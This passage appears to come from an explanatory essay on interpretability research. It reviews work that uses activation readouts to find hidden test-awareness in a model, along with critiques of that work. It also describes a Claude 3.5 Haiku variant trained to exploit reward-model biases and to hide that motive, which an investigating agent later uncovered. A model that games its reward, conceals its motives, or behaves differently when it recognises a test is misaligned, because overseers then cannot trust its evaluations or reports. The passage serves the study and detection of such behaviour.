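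To measure this more widely, the researchers took readouts at 50 random points in each response and counted the response as "aware" if any readout mentioned a test. More than 5% of the model's responses counted as aware on 10 of 16 standard tests. On seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it was being tested. The rate was 4% in ordinary coding sessions, and those responses came from two conversations about designing tests. The rates tended to fall when the researchers made the test prompts more realistic. They rose when the researchers pushed the activations towards awareness of being tested, and fell when they pushed them away from it.

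Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state differs between tests and real use. But that state might represent artificial wording or the format of an exam, and it would respond to more realistic prompts in the same way. One readout counted as aware supports their point, since it contained only a remark that a task was consistent with the format of a well-known programming test. A model can recognise a format without concluding that someone is testing it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also warn that the rates are suitable only for comparing situations and don't measure how strongly the model believes it is being tested.

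One experiment about hidden motives had a known answer. Earlier researchers had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit the biases of the system that rewards it, and to conceal this. Part of its training material described a fictional Oxford study of those biases. An AI agent investigating the model with readouts of its activations could identify the hidden motive without access to the training data, which agents with older tools had not reliably managed. The readouts correctly described the model's odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, as known biases of reward systems.

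This result goes further than the reconstruction score, because the readouts correctly described why the model behaved as it did. But the verbalizer started as a copy of the same altered model, so it had already learned the material about the fictional study. It might have recognised a typical habit and supplied the explanation from memory, as Nisbett and Wilson think people do. However, when the researchers took activations from a later layer, the readouts still mentioned particular biases but no longer connected them with reward systems, which suggests that the explanation depends on what the activation contains. Starting the verbalizer from an ordinary copy of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had not been trained on the fictional study, would test this more directly.
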